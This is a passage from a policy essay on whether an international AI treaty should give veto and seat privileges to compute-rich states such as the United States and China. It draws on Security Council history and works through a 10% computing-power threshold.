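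### The case for privileges

An agreement without the leading states would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that the strategic interests of both governments "must be accommodated". They also expect the permanent members of the Security Council and other powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

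Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider what compute-rich states would fear if AI chips had a built-in, tamper-resistant processor that enforced rules agreed between governments. If a large majority of states could approve changes to those rules, the leading states might expect the others to collude against them or make them share their technology, so they would bargain for a veto. The fear is reasonable, because most governments have few advanced chips and would gain from a rule that gave them access to American ones.

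American politics adds a practical reason for granting such privileges. A treaty still needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the League of Nations and accepted the UN with a veto. If a treaty created a body that could close an American company's data centre, its supporters would need a good answer for senators who asked how the United States could block the closure.

Two further arguments, from writers on nuclear weapons and the Security Council, also apply to AI. Acheson thought no voting rule could make states punish a great power, and Pérez Gil thinks a Council able to order coercion against one could start a war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. If an AI body ordered China to close a training centre and China refused, the other members would have to back down, cut off trade or attack. A Chinese veto would stop the body from issuing an order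 it could not enforce.

These are good reasons to protect a leading state from attack, severe sanctions and the forced transfer of its technology, but much weaker reasons to let it block an inspection. None of them justifies making the protection permanent.

### The case against them

A state given a lasting privilege for its computing power could keep it after its share of the world's computing power had fallen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts China's share of the performance of large AI machines at about 20% at the start of 2019, 40% at the start of 2022 and 15% in March 2025, although gaps in the data may explain the peak. Total AI computing capacity has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate it would grow 36-fold in three years, and today's chips would then make up less than 3% of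 it.

The United States has kept its lead despite this growth. Its share was about 70% in 2019 and 75% in 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have around 15%, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which leaves about 69% for the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory chips.

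The greater risk is that having the most computing power becomes a less reliable sign of leading in AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a three-year-old system with about one twenty-seventh of the computing. They also warn that a different approach to AI might need far less hardware. A treaty that gave lasting vetoes to the compute-rich states of 2026 might then protect the privileges of states that no longer led in AI.

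A veto can also shield its holder's violations, as Baruch argued about atomic energy. Under the draft AI agreement, either leading government could block a challenge inspection of its own sites. Neither government would have much reason to keep to a limit if it could not check that its rival was doing the same.

States without privileges may withhold their cooperation. The draft agreement gives no vote to the Netherlands or Taiwan, which have little AI computing power but are home to companies that the chip industry cannot do without. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that countries that wanted nuclear energy accepted strict safeguards because they had no other supplier, but that strict Western conditions on access to AI could drive countries towards China.

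Scher and colleagues' partial answer is that Washington and Beijing would be on the same side. They think a coalition led by the two could attract nearly all other states and suppress dangerous projects in the rest. But they estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. The two leaders would therefore need other governments to monitor chips and researchers in their own territory, and those governments could ask for something in return.

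Most of the evidence that privileges are hard to withdraw comes from the Security Council, where no amendment has removed a permanent seat or a veto in 81 years. The seats reserved for major industrial states at the International Labour Organization have also lasted, although no single state can block their abolition.

### Where the comparison with 1945 fails

An AI treaty might have to satisfy only two states, the United States and China, whereas the UN Charter had to satisfy five. Fewer states could block decisions, but agreement might be no easier because the two are each other's main rivals. When they disagreed, no third state of equal standing could broker a compromise, as France or Britain sometimes can on the Security Council. A council of two would at least be less likely to entrench a state included for regional balance.

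In 1945 governments commanded the armies they promised to the UN, but private companies own most AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, more than all of China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The American government can't make these companies comply with a limit just by voting for it. It would first need the legal power to impose the limit, and other states might reasonably ask it to pass such a law before they agreed to give it a privilege.

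AI also makes inspection more important. Everyone could see North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950, so the Council only had to decide how to respond. Outsiders can't easily see what a data centre's chips are computing, so a veto over inspection could prevent other states from learning of a violation.

Van der Merwe and Hadshar point out that the UN's founders expected it to have serious military forces of its own, which presumably made a veto seem more important to them. An AI inspectorate without forces would threaten its members less, so a broad veto is less necessary, although its inspectors might learn valuable secrets.

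The Carnegie Endowment argues that fear of mutual destruction eventually pushed Washington and Moscow into nuclear arms control, and that no comparable fear existed for AI in 2024. If the two leading governments still think they can win an AI race, the offer of a veto may not be enough to persuade them to join an international institution.

### Which privileges participation requires

The Charter gave its permanent members a seat, a veto, permanence and control over amendments as a single package. An AI treaty could grant any of these without the others.

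A state that leads in compute is unlikely to join an AI institution without a seat. The other members would lose little by giving it one, because the seat would only let it hear the evidence, take part in drafting and cast one vote.

A compute-rich state would probably also require a veto over coercion, but it might not need one over inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention is weak evidence for this. The United States, China and Russia all belong to it without having a veto over challenge inspections, but by 2025 no member had ever requested such an inspection, and a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one that might threaten national security. The International Atomic Energy Agency is also a poor precedent. No member of its board has a veto, but the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their own sites are open to its inspectors.

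Permanence is the hardest part of the privilege to defend as a condition of joining. A state needs protection only while the treaty binds it, so a temporary guarantee would be enough if the state could leave when the guarantee ended. In 1945 the United States demanded control over the use of its troops, and a veto with a time limit would have met that demand until the limit expired. A government that expected to decline would care more about permanence than one that expected to grow, so permanence may matter more to Beijing than to Washington.

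Control over amendments combines two powers. The first is the power to refuse new obligations for oneself. States normally have this power, because under ordinary treaty law an amendment binds only the states that accept it. The second is the power to stop all other states from changing the institution, which the Charter gives to the permanent members.

The ordinary rule would not work for training limits, since the United States would not accept a stricter limit that China had refused. Both would have to agree to any such change. But that does not justify letting either of them decide which other states get seats or whether its own privileges continue. The draft agreement gives its Executive Council power over training limits as well as over seats and privileges, but only the power over limits seems necessary to bring the leading states in.

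### Narrower designs and what a leading state would object to

#### Seats by criterion

A treaty could give privileged seats to whichever states currently meet a test, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. A leading state would object that it might lose its seat and still have to obey the treaty. It would also worry about who applied the test. If the members applied it by majority vote, they could drop a state for political reasons, as the board dropped South Africa in 1977. A numerical test leaves less room for political decisions but creates other problems, as the worked example below shows.

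#### Privileges that expire

The effect of an expiry date on a veto depends on what happens when members disagree about renewal. If the veto continues until members vote to end it, and its holder can block that vote, the date does not limit it. If the veto lapses unless two thirds of the members renew it, its holder has to keep that many members satisfied. A leading state would object that the others could demand cheap chips or access to its models before each renewal. It might also leave the institution shortly before a vote it expected to lose.

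Aarne and Petrie consider letting the rules on their chips expire after a set time, leaving a baseline set as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. The same idea could make expiring vetoes more acceptable. A state's general veto would lapse, but the treaty would still forbid other states to make it hand over its technology.

#### A veto that excludes inspection findings

The body could let inspectors visit sites and publish their findings without a vote, while leaving sanctions and the use of force subject to the veto. Gromyko was willing to discuss roughly this division in 1946. The leading states would object that inspectors might steal trade or military secrets, and that a hostile majority could use a finding to justify an attack.

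Routine checks could reduce the second worry, because nobody would have to accuse anybody. Aarne and Petrie suggest, for example, that testers take apart a random sample of new chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 tampered chips, but less than 10% with 100. Sampling would therefore probably catch large-scale cheating but miss the theft of one powerful model, which might need only a single compromised chip.

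#### Recusal

A rule of obligatory abstention would bar a state under investigation from voting. On a council of two, only the accuser would be left to decide, so recusal needs a larger council. On a council of two leading states and seven elected ones, for example, the seven could decide whether to grant China's request to inspect an American site.

Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of influencing the seven. They would also point out that almost any important question about AI could count as a dispute between them, so a broad rule would exclude them from most decisions. The Security Council's members have largely escaped their own duty to abstain by leaving "dispute" undefined. An AI treaty would do better to list the votes on which a member must abstain, such as whether to inspect its own site and whether it has broken a limit.

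#### Override by a large majority

One option is to let four fifths of the members override a veto. The United States would object that states with hardly any AI industry could then outvote it. Weighting the votes by computing power would address that objection, but China would then have a more serious one.

A member's share of the votes can differ from its real power, depending on the majority required. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) shows this using the International Monetary Fund, whose Board of Governors weights votes and usually decides by a 50% majority but requires 85% for some important issues. Suppose an AI body gave the United States 72% of the votes, China 10% and all the other states 18%, roughly their shares of computing power. With a 50% majority, the United States could decide everything alone. With an 85% majority, it could block any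 decision, while China could block nothing alone. If the other states voted together, China's vote would never change the result. The United States and the other states would have 90%, enough to pass a decision without China, while the United States and China would have only 82%, too little to pass one without the others.

An override of a veto that gave each state one vote would treat the two leading states alike. It would be easier to accept if it covered only inspections, appointments and the budget, because overriding a veto on force or severe sanctions would again risk an order that nobody could enforce.

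### A worked example: two named states or a 10% rule

A treaty signed in December 2026 could name the United States and China as veto holders, as the draft agreement does. Alternatively, it could give a veto to any state with more than 10% of the world's AI computing power and remeasure each state's share every three years.

The United States would easily qualify for privileges based on computing power. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up there. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US takes over 70% of global AI computing power"; 何, 2026) reports that the American share of new computing power was 78% in the first half of 2026. China's position depends on what the body counts.

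| Measure | China's share | Would China have a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of large clusters on its territory, May 2025 | 15% | Yes |
| Computing power received since 2022 | About 10% | Too close to say |
| Number of AI chips | About 18% | Yes |
| Electrical power of the chips its owners hold | About 11% | Narrowly |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI, the second and third from its customs data, and the fourth from its ownership data as Europe 2031 cites them. China does better by number of chips because it relies more on weaker chips. Delegations negotiating the definition would therefore be negotiating over China's veto.

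#### Who gains and who loses

On present figures, the 10% rule would give a veto either to the same two states as the named list or to the United States alone. By the customs measure, all the other states together hold about 18% of computing power, so one of them would need more than half of that to qualify. If the forecast of 5% is right, Europe would not qualify in 2031 even as a single bloc. Britain, France and Russia would get no veto under either the rule or the list, although all three would have one if the treaty copied the Security Council.

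Outsiders would still have some reason to prefer the rule. India or Japan could one day obtain a veto by building enough data centres, while under the named list either would need American and Chinese consent to an amendment. China has the most to lose from the rule, because it would give up a secure veto for an uncertain one, and if it fell below the threshold, its main rival would be the only state with a veto. China would be hard to persuade to sign such a treaty, or to stay in it after an unfavourable measurement.

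#### How states could manipulate the measure

The United States could try to push China below 10% by tightening its controls on chip exports. China could respond by timing its imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. That stock would equal about 3.5% of the world's computing power, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. The body would have to decide whether chips in Hong Kong already counted as China's.

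It would also have to decide whether to count smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. The ownership data behind the 11% figure leave these chips out. By the middle estimate they would equal nearly 4% of the world total, so counting them could decide whether China passed 10%. To claim them, China would have to admit to having them, and the United States would object to rewarding the evasion of its export controls with a veto.

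Official records would not settle how much compute each state has. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Tavenner (2026) writes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers are increasingly interested in technical methods for checking where chips are. An AI body would need a similar method that both governments trusted.

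Counting computing power by location would reward states that host foreign companies' data centres, while counting it by ownership would credit those centres to the companies' home countries, mostly the United States. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show that the two counts can differ widely. In their division of the AI supply chain, Swiss companies hold nine positions, but activities on Swiss territory account for only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. They add that neither connection alone establishes government control, which a veto holder would need to keep its promises. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which neither method would credit to China.

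A rich state might buy enough chips to qualify. Ten per cent of the 17.1 million total is 1.7 million H100 equivalents. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16, these would have cost around $53 billion. The state would then have to keep buying chips to maintain its share. If the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a state that started with 10% and added nothing would have 0.3% three years later. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the recent growth rate of quarterly sales at 2.5-fold a year, and even if the total grew at that slower rate, the state would have only 0.6%. The privileges would therefore give the treaty's members a new reason to build data centres, even though the treaty is intended to restrain AI.

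The rule would give states a reason to disclose their compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of them. To prove that it was above 10%, China would have to declare its chips and let inspectors count them, which would provide the information a treaty would need anyway. Beijing would certainly object, but it would have to choose between secrecy and a veto, a choice that the named list does not impose.

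Since the rule would probably select the same two states for some years, governments could avoid most of these disputes by naming the United States and China for a fixed term. A nine-year term would cover three measurement periods, and renewal could depend on a vote of all the members. During that term, China's veto would not depend on American export licences, and no state could gain a veto by stockpiling chips. The treaty could make each veto conditional on declaring chips and admitting inspectors. The leading states would object to a vote in the ninth year, but by then the members would know more about whether computing power still decided who led in AI.
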